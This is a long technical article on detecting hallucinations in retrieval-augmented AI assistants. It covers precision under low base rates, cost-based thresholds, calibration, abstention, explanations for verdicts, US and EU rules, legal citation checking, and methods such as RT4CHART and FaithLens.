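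| Classification | The same claims, with passages chosen by people | Hallucinated claims flagged and sound claims passed |
| Whole detector | The assistant's answer | Hallucinations caught and false alarms |

Suppose the detector wrongly passes the claim that guidelines recommend the stroke drug for everyone over 65. If the classifier still passes the claim when given the right passage from the guideline, the classifier is at fault. If it flags the claim once it has that passage, the search is at fault. If the detector never checks whether the recommendation was based on the trial, the splitter probably dropped the word "so".

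The hospital should choose its threshold on one part of the sample and measure the results on another, because a threshold will usually do a little worse on new claims than on the ones used to choose it. The hospital should also repeat the test when the assistant, the documents or the detector changes.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 84% of hallucinated claims and passes 84% of sound ones. This would be better than MiniCheck's average on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. The hospital uses it on 1,000 claims, 5% of which are hallucinated.

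| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Sound claims | 152 | 798 | 950 |
| Total | 194 | 806 | 1,000 |

A doctor who follows up all 194 flags will find only 42 hallucinations, so about 22% of the flags are right. The detector is still useful, since just 1% of the claims it passes are hallucinated, compared with 5% of claims before checking.

The reason is that sound claims greatly outnumber hallucinated ones. If r is the detector's recall, s is the share of sound claims that it passes, and b is the base rate, meaning the share of all claims that are hallucinated, then

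precision = r × b / (r × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b)).

With r and s both at 84%, precision is 84% when half the claims are hallucinated, 57% when a fifth are, and 7% when 1.5% are. Das and colleagues found the 1.5% rate for the best system on their questions about the GDPR. A benchmark in which half the claims are hallucinated therefore makes flags look much more reliable than they would be for an assistant that rarely hallucinates.

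Kaman (2026), in *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion*, also found a low base rate. Kaman split 1,350 RAGTruth answers from three older open models into links, which are pairs of related words such as "fire" and "extinguish". Only 7.4% of the links were hallucinated, although about half the answers contained a hallucination.

False alarms also add up over a long answer. If the detector passes 84% of sound claims and its errors are independent, it has about a 17% chance (0.84^10) of raising no flag on an answer with ten sound claims. The chance falls to 4% for an answer with 18 sound claims, the average length in Das and colleagues' GDPR test. To leave 90% of sound ten-claim answers unflagged, the detector would have to pass about 99% of sound claims.

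These figures rest on some artificial assumptions. Real detectors rarely catch hallucinated claims at the same rate as they pass sound ones, and changing the threshold usually improves one rate but worsens the other. Both rates also depend on the kind of claim. A detector that easily confirms an enrolment figure may fail on most claims that need a calculation.

The errors are unlikely to be independent either. If the search misses the trial report, the detector may wrongly flag every claim about the trial. False alarms would then cluster in fewer answers, and more than 17% of the sound ten-claim answers would have no flags. In the extreme case, where the detector got all ten claims in an answer right or all ten wrong, 84% of those answers would have no flags. A local test can directly count the sound answers that receive at least one flag.

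### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a hallucination than to raise a false alarm. A doctor might spend a minute checking a false alarm, but a missed hallucination about a drug could lead to a wrong prescription.

Let p be the probability that a claim is hallucinated, C_false alarm the cost of flagging a sound claim, and C_miss the cost of passing a hallucinated one. Flagging the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm, and passing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

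p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false alarm,

which rearranges to

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

A threshold of 2% is very strict. If 5% of claims are hallucinated, a claim has a 5% chance of being hallucinated before the detector checks it, so the detector should flag the claim unless the evidence lowers that chance below 2%.

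The same reasoning shows when the detector in the 1,000-claim example is worth using. The table compares the total harm from its errors with the harm from flagging nothing and from flagging everything, counting each false alarm as one unit of harm.

| Cost of a miss | Flag nothing | Use the detector | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 160 | 950 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 552 | 950 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 1,752 | 950 |

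If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, this detector does more harm than good. It becomes worthwhile when a miss is at least 3.6 times as bad. Above about 100 times, the doctor would do better to check every claim, because even though only 1% of the claims the detector passes are hallucinations, that would be too many. A more accurate detector would be useful over a wider range of these ratios.

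The threshold can vary by claim. If missing a wrong enrolment figure is only five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for that claim is 1/6, or about 17%. The claim about who should take the drug could still have a threshold of 2%.

These estimates are rough, and the rule assumes that the doctor corrects every hallucination the detector flags and that every false alarm does the same amount of harm. A doctor who has seen many false alarms may start to ignore the flags, which would make both assumptions wrong.

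### Calibration

The cost rule works only if the detector's score is a real probability. A detector is calibrated if, among the claims to which it gives a 10% chance of being hallucinated, about 10% really are, and likewise for other values. One common measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the claims into groups with similar scores and computes

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |h_g − p_g|,

where n_g is the number of claims in group g, N is the total number of claims, h_g is the share of the group's claims that are hallucinated, and p_g is the group's average score. A perfectly calibrated detector has an ECE of 0.

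A detector can rank claims well and still be badly calibrated. Kaman's method gave a hallucinated link a higher risk score than a sound one 79.3% of the time, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.349. Its risk scores were much too high because they start from an assumed hallucination rate of 50%, when the true rate was 7.4%.

*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) describes a detector designed to give calibrated scores. The detector divides the source and the answer into sections of 320 tokens, and two existing NLI models score the pairs of sections. A simple classifier combines the highest and average scores with measures of length and word overlap. Goswami and Kurra divided the data into five parts and predicted the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the other four.

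They then converted the classifier's outputs into probabilities. For question answering they used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the classifier's outputs and the correct labels. For summaries and dialogue they used isotonic regression, which fits a series of rising steps and can therefore take more varied shapes. The ECE was between 0.005 and 0.013 on the three tasks. They apparently fitted these curves to the same predictions they used to measure the ECE, so the error on new answers would probably be larger.

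For each task, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with at least 70% precision, instead of using the rule based on costs. The thresholds were 0.377 for summaries, 0.395 for question answering and 0.421 for dialogue. This rule limits false alarms but doesn't account for how serious a miss would be.

HALT-RAG's precision and calibration would not hold at a hospital with a different base rate of hallucinations. Goswami and Kurra tested the detector on HaluEval, a benchmark that includes deliberately written hallucinations, and their results imply that about half the answers were hallucinated. For summaries, recall was 85% and precision was 71%. If only 5% of summaries were hallucinated and the detector's error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 12%.

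If only the base rate differs, the correction is simple. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a base rate of 50% gives odds of 1 and a base rate of 5% gives odds of 1/19. Dividing each score's odds by 19 adjusts them to the lower base rate. A score of 0.50 becomes a probability of 5%, and the summary threshold of 0.377 becomes about 3%. The 2% threshold from the cost rule corresponds to an original score of about 0.28.

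This correction isn't enough if the hospital's hallucinations are also harder to detect than the benchmark's, or if the search returns irrelevant passages, which HaluEval doesn't test. In either case, the hospital would have to fit a new curve to labelled claims from its own sample. The new curve changes the probabilities but keeps the claims in the same order, apart from ties.

Kaman suggests avoiding probabilities by having a reviewer check a fixed share of the links, starting with the riskiest. This needs only a good ranking and makes the workload predictable, but the reviewer would check the same share however many mistakes the assistant was making. In the test, checking the riskiest 20% of the links found 60% of the hallucinated ones, and 36.5% of the riskiest 5% were hallucinated.

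### Leaving uncertain claims to a person

A detector can abstain on claims it is unsure about and send them to a person. To extend the cost rule to this case, suppose that the system deletes flagged claims automatically, that a review costs C_review, and that the reviewer is always right. Review then has a lower expected cost than passing the claim when p > C_review / C_miss, and a lower expected cost than deleting it when p < 1 − C_review / C_false alarm. If deleting a sound claim costs 1, a miss costs 50 and a review costs 0.5, the system should pass claims with p below 1%, delete those with p above 50% and send the rest to the reviewer.

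Goswami and Kurra tested abstention by having HALT-RAG leave out about 10% of cases. The table also gives recall after abstention, calculated from their precision and F1 scores.

| Task | Precision, all cases | Precision with abstention | Recall, all cases | Recall with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 71% | 80% | 85% | 77% |
| Question answering | 98% | 99.8% | 97% | 96% |
| Dialogue | 71% | 78% | 78% | 67% |

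The HALT-RAG paper presents the higher precision as useful in high-stakes applications, but the fall in recall may matter more there. If the recall calculation counts hallucinations sent to a human reviewer as misses, the fall could be harmless, because the reviewer might catch them. If it covers only the cases HALT-RAG decided itself, the detector passed a larger share of the hallucinations in those cases with no one reviewing them. A hospital would need to know how many hallucinations were in the cases sent to a reviewer and how many were in the cases HALT-RAG decided.

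Abstention also can't help when the detector assigns high confidence to a wrong verdict, which could happen if it checked the stroke reply against an outdated guideline.

### From claim verdicts to a verdict on the answer

Some systems need one decision about a whole answer, such as whether to show it or ask the model to rewrite it. The strictest rule flags an answer if any of its claims is hallucinated. Yu and colleagues use this rule and label an answer "contradicted" if the evidence contradicts at least one claim, even if other claims merely lack support.

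A more lenient rule requires several flagged claims. With the 84% detector and independent errors, the results for ten-claim answers would be:

| Flag the answer if the detector flags | Sound answers flagged | Answers with one hallucinated claim flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim | 83% | 97% |
| At least two claims | 49% | 73% |
| At least three claims | 21% | 39% |

None of these rules works well. Requiring more flags reduces false alarms but misses many of the answers that contain a single hallucination. Das and colleagues found that half of the affected GDPR answers contained only one. Rules based on the average score or the share of supported claims have the same weakness, so a better classifier would help more than a different rule.

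The strict rule's results also depend on how finely the splitter divides the text. When Schopf and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to split each claim into smaller ones, judge them separately and combine the results, its F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.44. The model often rejected a claim because of one unsupported detail, while the experts had accepted it because the reference supported its general meaning. The experts' approach may be reasonable for a scientific summary, but if the unsupported detail is a drug dose, it could be the most important part of the claim.

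Another approach is to give the answer the score of its riskiest part. Kaman did this with links, and the method ranked a hallucinated answer above a sound one 67.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% when ranking individual links. A single score that is too high can make a sound answer look risky, and a longer answer is more likely to contain one.

The riskiest score also understates the danger when many claims are slightly doubtful. If the probabilities p₁ to p_N are calibrated and the claims are independent, the probability that an answer contains at least one hallucination is

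1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N).

If an answer contains ten claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being hallucinated, the chance that at least one is hallucinated is 18%, even though no single claim exceeds the 2% threshold. If hallucinations cluster, for instance because the assistant received the wrong document, that chance would be lower, but the affected answers would contain more errors.

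## Why a verdict without reasons falls short in high-stakes settings

Even when a detector flags the right claim, a doctor who sees only the word "hallucinated" still has to work out what is wrong. Si and colleagues object that most classifiers return only a prediction, so users can't easily find the error or see why the claim failed, and have less reason to trust the result. Bergeron and colleagues call such classifiers unsuitable "when explainability is mandatory". Their main example is finance, where companies use RAG systems to answer questions about law and compliance. They argue that users there must see which passages support or contradict a claim. They also state that regulations require traceable justifications for decisions, though they don't cite a particular regulation.

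Both teams built detectors that write explanations, so they have an interest in making this argument. But the stroke example shows that the problem is real, because a detector could label part of the reply "hallucinated" for at least five reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Reason for the label | What the doctor should do |
|---|---|
| The detector had only the trial report, which doesn't mention guidelines | Look for the guideline |
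| The guideline says "may be considered" for patients with atrial fibrillation, and the reply says "recommend" for everyone over 65 | Correct the wording and the group of patients |
| The guideline doesn't rely on the trial | Remove the "so" |
| The trial report contains 10% and 7% but not 30% | Keep the figure and add the two rates |
| The search returned a trial of a different dose | Check the claim against the right trial |

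In the last two cases the reply's figure is correct, and a doctor who trusted the label might delete it.

A bare label is also hard to contest, because the doctor has to repeat the whole check to show that it is wrong. If the hospital investigates a prescribing error months later, it can't tell from a hallucination score of 0.91 whether the detector used a withdrawn edition of the guideline. It could find this out from a record of the passage and its date.

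However, a detector can solve much of this without writing explanations. Claim-by-claim verdicts show which statement failed. If the detector labels contradicted claims separately from claims missing from the evidence, the doctor knows whether to correct the claim or search again. A quoted passage with its source gives the doctor something to check and record. An explanation helps most when the fault isn't obvious from the passage alone, as with the 30% figure, where the doctor needs to see the calculation. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to a bare label than to a detector that quotes its evidence without comment.

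### Right labels for the wrong reasons

A verdict can be correct even though the evidence behind it doesn't justify it. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, measured how often this happens. They asked small open models to judge claims and to quote evidence for each claim they labelled supported. An NLI model then checked whether the quotation entailed the claim. Their measure, the Warranted Supports Proportion, is

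WSP = (supported verdicts whose quoted evidence entails the claim) / (all supported verdicts).

A verdict without a usable quotation lowers the model's score. The table compares this score with label accuracy on two datasets. In FEVER, each claim came with one relevant sentence, while in DP the models had to use several retrieved documents.

| Model | FEVER accuracy | FEVER WSP | DP accuracy | DP WSP |
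|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 88.2% | 68.7% | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7% | 47.8% | 67.4% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.7% | 49.7% | 61.9% | 37.2% |

On DP, the most accurate model had the lowest WSP and the least accurate had the highest. Someone who chose a model by accuracy alone would have picked the one whose quotations least often justified its verdicts.

In some failures, the quotation was on the right topic but about a different date, quantity or event. In others, the model combined facts from several documents that didn't describe the same event. A detector could make the first kind of mistake if it checked the enrolment claim against a sentence saying that 412 patients completed the trial. Its verdict would be right, because 412 patients did enrol, but using the number who completed a trial as the number who enrolled would fail if some patients had dropped out. A doctor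 who saw the quotation could notice that it was about completion rather than enrolment.

The WSP figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the NLI model often rejects adequate evidence. Dey and Collomosse tested it on the annotators' own evidence for claims the models had labelled supported. It confirmed only 58.5% of the claims that really were supported, and 8.2% of those that weren't. If those rates also held on DP, Llama's 29.7% would mean about 43% of its "supported" verdicts had adequate evidence. This correction is rough, because the test used single, clear sentences from other datasets. Llama also sometimes gave no usable quotation, which accounts for part of its low score.

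Better evidence sometimes came with lower accuracy. Dey and Collomosse's method, SIFT, has the model extract quotations for the who, what, when, where, why and how of a claim, then check them against the whole claim. On DP, this raised Llama's WSP from 29.7% to 68.1% but lowered its accuracy from 67.4% to 53.8%. Some of the correct verdicts it lost were probably lucky guesses, but SIFT also rejected claims that had good support. With a larger Qwen model, tested on part of DP, SIFT raised both WSP (from 34.2% to 60.3%) and accuracy (from 56.0% to 67.5%). Even that model has only 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the best current models.

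Models and human experts can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, used several sets of instructions to ask three language models whether medical chatbots' answers left out anything patients needed to know to stay safe. They compared the models' verdicts with clinicians' assessments of 540 answers in one dataset and 1,281 in another. The table covers the cases where a model and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete.

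| Reasons given by the model and the clinicians | Share of 8,725 shared "incomplete" verdicts |
|---|---|
| Same main concern | 24.6% |
| Partial overlap | 45.2% |
| Entirely different | 30.2% |

One answer was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician objected that it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The model flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. A rewrite based on the model's feedback would still have lacked the warning about falling weights.

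These percentages are rough. GPT-5 Mini, which compared the reasons, was also one of the three models tested, and the same answers appear many times because each model judged them under different instructions. For the larger dataset, the clinicians' "verdicts" came from GPT-4.1 applying criteria that clinicians had written. An answer can also leave out many things, so two reviewers can easily choose different omissions, while a single claim checked against evidence usually has fewer possible faults. Disagreement about reasons is therefore probably less common in hallucination detection, but agreement on the label still doesn't show that a detector found the right fault.

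### US rules on medical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on January 29, 2026, explains which software for health professionals does not count as a device. One of the law's four conditions is that the software must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software when they treat a patient.

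To meet this condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the sources behind a recommendation, describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, and alert the professional to missing patient data. The FDA also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. This bias gets worse in urgent situations, when a professional is also unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA therefore considers that software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition.

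An assistant that recommends the stroke drug could help the doctor review the basis for its recommendation by showing the current guideline and how the patient fits its criteria. Adding the label "supported" would not help, because it gives the doctor one more output to trust. Software that fails the condition counts as a device, so the FDA can regulate it, but failing doesn't make the software illegal. The guidance is not binding, and developers can satisfy the law in other ways.

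The rule applies to software that provides or supports recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. A separate detector that only compares sentences with documents may not fit that description. If the detector is part of the assistant and deletes or rewrites its advice, the FDA would have more reason to treat the two as one product. In either case, the doctor must be able to review the basis for the medical recommendation, which is different from getting a reason for each of the detector's verdicts.

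### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the system. When an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to have the organisation explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

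In July 2026, the European Union postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The postponed rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

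The postponement does not cover Article 86, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments leave other dates unchanged. The right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only systems listed in Annex III. The EU has postponed the article that classifies those systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027. An assistant that gives doctors drug information would probably not be listed in Annex III.

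Article 14 could apply directly to a hallucination detector if the detector were itself high-risk, as it might be if it served as a safety component of a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Otherwise, Article 14 applies at most to the system the detector checks. Article 14 requires effective oversight, and reasons may help with that, but it doesn't require a written reason for every output.

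Article 86 places its duty on the organisation that made the decision. Suppose a health insurer uses a high-risk AI system to set a customer's premium, and a detector removes a statement about the customer's health from the system's report. If the removal affects the premium, the insurer might have to explain the removal, which would be difficult if it had stored only the label "hallucinated".

### Lawyers' duty to check citations

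The duty to check is clearest for lawyers. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. A detector's "supported" label may help with that inquiry, but the lawyer remains responsible if the label is wrong.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and report that courts are imposing heavier sanctions because lighter ones failed to deter people. They divide hallucinated citations into five types:

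- The case does not exist.
- The case name and the reference belong to different cases.
- The case is right, but the cited page doesn't support the statement.
- The quoted words do not appear in the case.
- The case does not support the statement.

A lawyer might be able to fix a wrong page number in minutes, but if the cited case doesn't support the statement, the argument may have no basis. The label "hallucinated citation" covers both errors without distinguishing them.

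Liu and colleagues also tested models on 1,300 short texts. Most were excerpts from real briefs, half of them with planted errors, and the rest were case summaries written by language models. About a quarter of the citations were wrong. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the wrong citations when it could search legal databases, but its F1 of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of its flags were correct. A lawyer who received only labels would have to check each flagged citation for all five faults, and would usually find none. In real filings with fewer errors, an even larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

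Wrong page numbers were especially hard to detect. GPT-5 caught only 52.8% of them, partly because it couldn't always access page numbers. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, found a similar weakness in 14 model configurations. They caught 93% to 100% of citations that Verma had changed to the wrong case, but only 37% to 61% of those changed to the wrong page of a court opinion. When told to check that the cited page supported the claim, the models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

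Verma concludes that the models confuse recognising the right legal topic with verifying support for a statement. Dey and Collomosse found the same fault when models quoted evidence that was merely on topic. A lawyer who sees only "supported" can't tell whether the model verified the statement or just recognised its topic. If the tool also shows the passage it relied on, the lawyer can read it and decide whether it supports the statement.

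Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes the Mellea Legal Requirements Checker, which two master's students built to extract the case citations from a document and verify that each case is real and supports the text. Developers using IBM's Mellea framework write rules for a language model's output as ordinary code, and the framework prompts the model again until the output satisfies them. Such rules could require a quotation to appear word for word in the opinion, but they are much less able to ensure that the quotation supports the lawyer's argument.

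The students tested the tool on 26 public court filings, and it took about eight minutes per document, which is fast enough for a lawyer to run before signing. But the announcement gives no accuracy figures and doesn't describe what the lawyer receives. All 26 filings contained falsified citations, so the test couldn't measure how often the tool flags a filing that has none. If the output is only a list of labels, a lawyer would still have to open each case to meet the duty under Rule 11. Links to the supporting passages would make that work much shorter.

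### What other tools return

Some available tools return little more than a label, while others add a written report. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024) describes a service that extracts citations from up to about 50 pages of text, identifies those that are invalid or ambiguous, and matches the valid ones to court opinions in its database. For a non-existent case, this label is nearly a full explanation, since the lawyer mainly needs to know that the service couldn't find the case. But a match shows only that the case exists, so the lawyer still has to read the opinion to see whether it supports the argument.

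IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 checks whether answers agree with their source documents. According to Bergeron and colleagues, it returns a yes-or-no score and can also show its reasoning. A developer can therefore set up the same detector to give only the score in one product and to include its reasoning in another.

Two commercial legal products return reports. LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) describes one that gives law firm partners an audit trail, before they sign a document, showing that the product has checked every legal and factual citation in it. This record helps a firm defend its procedures, but it doesn't by itself show that the checks were right.

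Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepards and KeyCite* (2026) describes a Filevine product that searches for court opinions with reasoning similar to a passage the user highlights. Language models then summarise any conflicts, and the report gives each opinion a severity rating and a written discussion. The article also notes that false support for an argument often comes from a dissent or from a court's account of a case's history. The quoted words do appear in the opinion, so a quotation alone could mislead the lawyer. For a dissent, an explanation would have to add that the words come from a judge who disagreed with the decision.

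### Where a label is enough

The claim that label-only detectors are unfit for high-stakes use is convincing when a person has to act on an individual verdict, as the doctor and the lawyer do. But it is too broad, because some other high-stakes uses need only accurate labels.

A hospital choosing between two assistants mainly needs to know which one hallucinates less. It can estimate this by counting the detector's labels, and its staff need to read the evidence for only a sample of claims to check that the detector is working properly. Choosing between detectors requires more care, because Dey and Collomosse's results show that a detector's labels can be accurate even when its evidence is poor.

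Reviewers can also use scores without reasons to decide which answers to read first, since they will examine the evidence anyway. This saves work only if the scores put the worst answers near the top. In DeLucia and colleagues' test, clinicians would have had to review 90% to 92% of the answers to find 90% of the incomplete ones. Adding reasons would not have solved this problem, because the models could barely distinguish complete answers from incomplete ones.

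Developers can also use labels to train models. Si and colleagues rewarded FaithLens whenever its label was correct, which a program can check. They added a separate reward for explanations because a correct label doesn't guarantee a good explanation. The label reward may be enough for a model that only has to produce labels, although it also rewards correct labels reached through poor evidence.

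The case for explanations is also weaker when decisions are urgent. The FDA assumes that a doctor in an emergency has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. If so, the doctor is unlikely to have time to read why a detector flagged it. An accurate detector that returns only labels may then be more useful than a less accurate one that also gives reasons.

A system can also block flagged claims automatically if it has something safe to show instead. For example, the hospital's assistant could replace its sentence about guidelines with a link to the guideline. The doctor would lose a convenient summary but wouldn't need to know why the detector had rejected it. The hospital should still store the evidence behind each decision so its staff can find out why if the detector blocks correct claims.

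Blocking is more dangerous when leaving out a true claim could do as much harm as showing a false one. If the detector wrongly deleted a warning that the stroke drug can cause serious bleeding, the doctor might prescribe it to a patient who should not take it. The doctor would never have seen the warning, so would have no reason to question the deletion.

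## Producing an explanation with the verdict

A detector can explain its verdict in several ways. The table lists them from least to most informative, with an example of each for the claim that guidelines recommend the stroke drug for everyone over 65.

| Output | What the doctor would see |
|---|---|
| Marked span | "... so guidelines **recommend it for everyone over 65**." |
| Quoted evidence | The guideline's sentence that the drug "may be considered" over 65 in patients with atrial fibrillation |
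| Three-way label with a passage | "Contradicted", with the same sentence from the guideline |
| Written justification | "The guideline lets doctors consider the drug for patients over 65 who have atrial fibrillation. The reply turns this into a recommendation for everyone over 65." |
| Proposed correction | "Under the guideline, doctors may consider the drug for patients over 65 with atrial fibrillation." |

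Each addition saves the doctor some work but gives the detector another chance to make a mistake. It can mark the wrong words, quote a passage that is on topic but doesn't settle the claim, misdescribe the passage in a justification, or add a new error in a correction.

### Marking the doubtful words

LettuceDetect is a small model trained to label each token of an answer as supported or hallucinated, so that an application can highlight the hallucinated words. Yu and colleagues compared it with their own detector, RT4CHART, by counting the characters that each detector and the human annotators had marked, so precision and recall here apply to marked text rather than whole claims.

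| Test set | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ | LettuceDetect | 91.2% | 13.5% | 23.5% |
| RAGTruth++ | RT4CHART | 50.8% | 33.6% | 40.4% |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | LettuceDetect | 72.7% | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | RT4CHART | 39.9% | 58.6% | 47.5% |

LettuceDetect was usually right about the words it marked, but it missed most of the hallucinated text. RT4CHART found more, partly because it often marks whole sentences, including the parts that are sound. Marking whole sentences would not help with the stroke reply, a single sentence that contains both sound and unsound claims.

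Locating the hallucinated text in an answer is harder than detecting that the answer contains a hallucination. When Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to mark the hallucinations on RAGTruth++ in one step, it identified the affected answers with an F1 of 72.7%, not far below RT4CHART's 77.6%, but its F1 for the marked text was only 8.1%.

### A label with matching passages

RT4CHART also shows which passages led to each label. It works in four steps:

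1. A language model splits each sentence of the answer into claims. It doesn't see the documents, so they can't affect how it words the claims.
2. The detector divides the documents into overlapping sections of 25 sentences. A language model compares the claim with each section and labels it supported, contradicted or not in the evidence.
3. The detector combines these labels. If any section contradicts the claim, the label is "contradicted". Otherwise, one supporting section is enough for "supported".
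4. The model checks the claim again with all the documents in view. If step 3 found support or a contradiction, the model gets the relevant section as a hint. It then gives a final label and quotes the sentences behind it.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the last step with the rules for a free subscription trial. The claim in the answer is that new users who verify their identity can get one seven-day extension. Three sentences together support this claim, covering the plan, the users and the extension. If the sections were only two sentences long, no section would contain all three, and step 3 would label the claim "not in the evidence". Step 4 finds the three sentences together and changes the label to "supported".

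On RAGTruth++, the full check raised the share of hallucinated answers caught from 65.5% to 71.8% with almost no loss of precision. On RAGTruth-Enhance, it caught more hallucinated answers but also produced more false alarms, and F1 stayed the same.

The quoted passages are less reliable than the labels. For each contradicted claim, the RAGTruth-Enhance annotations include the contradicting passages. RT4CHART detected 40.9% of the answers that contained a contradiction. Within those answers, its quotations covered 59.1% of the contradicting text, and about half of what it quoted was relevant. GPT-4o mini, used in a single step, did worse, detecting 27.5% of the contradictions and quoting 34.9% of the contradicting text. RT4CHART may flag some of the contradictions it misses as "not in the evidence", but it then shows no passage.

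This rule suits a claim on a subject that the documents never mention, but not the guideline claim, which could reasonably get either label. The doctor would see the guideline's sentence if RT4CHART labelled the claim "contradicted", but would see nothing if it labelled the claim "not in the evidence", even though that sentence is what they need. Showing the closest passage even for unsupported claims would solve this.

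RT4CHART might also pass the guideline claim, because Yu and colleagues found that it sometimes treats cautious evidence and a more confident claim as equivalent when they cover the same topic. It can also flag sound answers when the documents repeat or contradict each other. Checking an answer cost about one cent with GPT-4o mini. Yu and colleagues recommend using RT4CHART to find suspicious answers rather than to replace human review.

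### FaithLens: learning to write a justification

Some claims, such as the 30% figure, need a written justification as well as a quotation. FaithLens, the classifier that Si and colleagues built, therefore estimates

P(e, y | document, claim),

where e is the explanation and y is the label, instead of only P(y | document, claim). It first writes out its reasoning r, then an explanation for the user, and finally the label. By the rules of probability, the chance of a particular output is

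P(r, e, y | document, claim) = P(r | document, claim) × P(e | r, document, claim) × P(y | r, e, document, claim).

The last term shows that the explanation can influence the label, because the model writes the explanation first, but not that it does.

Existing training data had labels but no explanations. Si and colleagues gave 35,554 labelled examples to DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, which wrote its reasoning, an explanation and its own label for each. They then applied three filters in order.

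| Filter | Keeps an example if | Examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Label | DeepSeek's label matches the original one | 14,258 |
| Explanation | The explanation makes the correct label more likely | 4,363 |
| Diversity | The example helps with several kinds of claim | 5,004 |

The label filter removed 40% of the examples. This is a surprisingly high share for a model that scored 84.4 macro-F1 in Si and colleagues' test, so some of the original labels may have been wrong.

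The explanation filter uses perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability. For a single-token label, perplexity is 1 divided by the label's probability. Si and colleagues measured the correct label's perplexity with Llama 3.1 8B, the model they were about to train, first with only DeepSeek's reasoning and then with the explanation added. If the explanation raised the label's probability from 80% to 90%, perplexity would fall from 1.25 to 1.11, and the filter would keep the example. The filter would probably reject an explanation that added nothing to the reasoning.

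For the diversity filter, Si and colleagues sorted the examples into ten groups by meaning and took the most typical one from each. They kept an example if showing it to Llama as a worked example lowered the perplexity of the correct label for at least five of those ten typical examples.

Llama learned to imitate the remaining 11,929 examples. Si and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on another 16,714. For each of these, the model wrote seven responses, and training favoured those with the highest rewards in the group. The reward was

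R = R_label + R_explanation + R_format,

where each part is 1 or 0. The first part rewards a correct label and the last rewards the right format. For the middle part, an untrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B reads the document, the claim and the explanation. The explanation earns its reward if this weaker model then chooses the correct label.

The reader has to be weak for this to work well. When Si and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the reader, the explanations' quality score fell from 90.4 to 86.5. They suggest that a strong model can ignore a bad explanation and work out the label from the document, so bad explanations earn rewards too.

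Even with a weak reader, the reward can credit an unhelpful explanation. For example, "The document does not support this claim" could lead the reader to the right label while telling a doctor nothing new. Unlike the earlier filter, this reward also doesn't compare results with and without the explanation, so it can credit an explanation the reader didn't need. Si and colleagues tried rewarding a fall in perplexity instead, but both the labels and the explanations got worse.

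### What each part of FaithLens contributes

Si and colleagues removed parts of the training one at a time. GPT-4.1 graded the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, and the table gives the average as a percentage.

| Version | Macro-F1 | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Full FaithLens | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| No training on DeepSeek's examples | 83.4 | 88.1 |
| No filters | 81.2 | 82.3 |
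| No label filter | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| No explanation filter | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| No diversity filter | 85.0 | 89.3 |
| No reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| No explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 71.9 |

The explanation filter improved the explanations by 7.0 points and the explanation reward improved them by 5.7, but each improved the labels by less than one point. A system can therefore give much worse explanations than another with nearly the same label accuracy.

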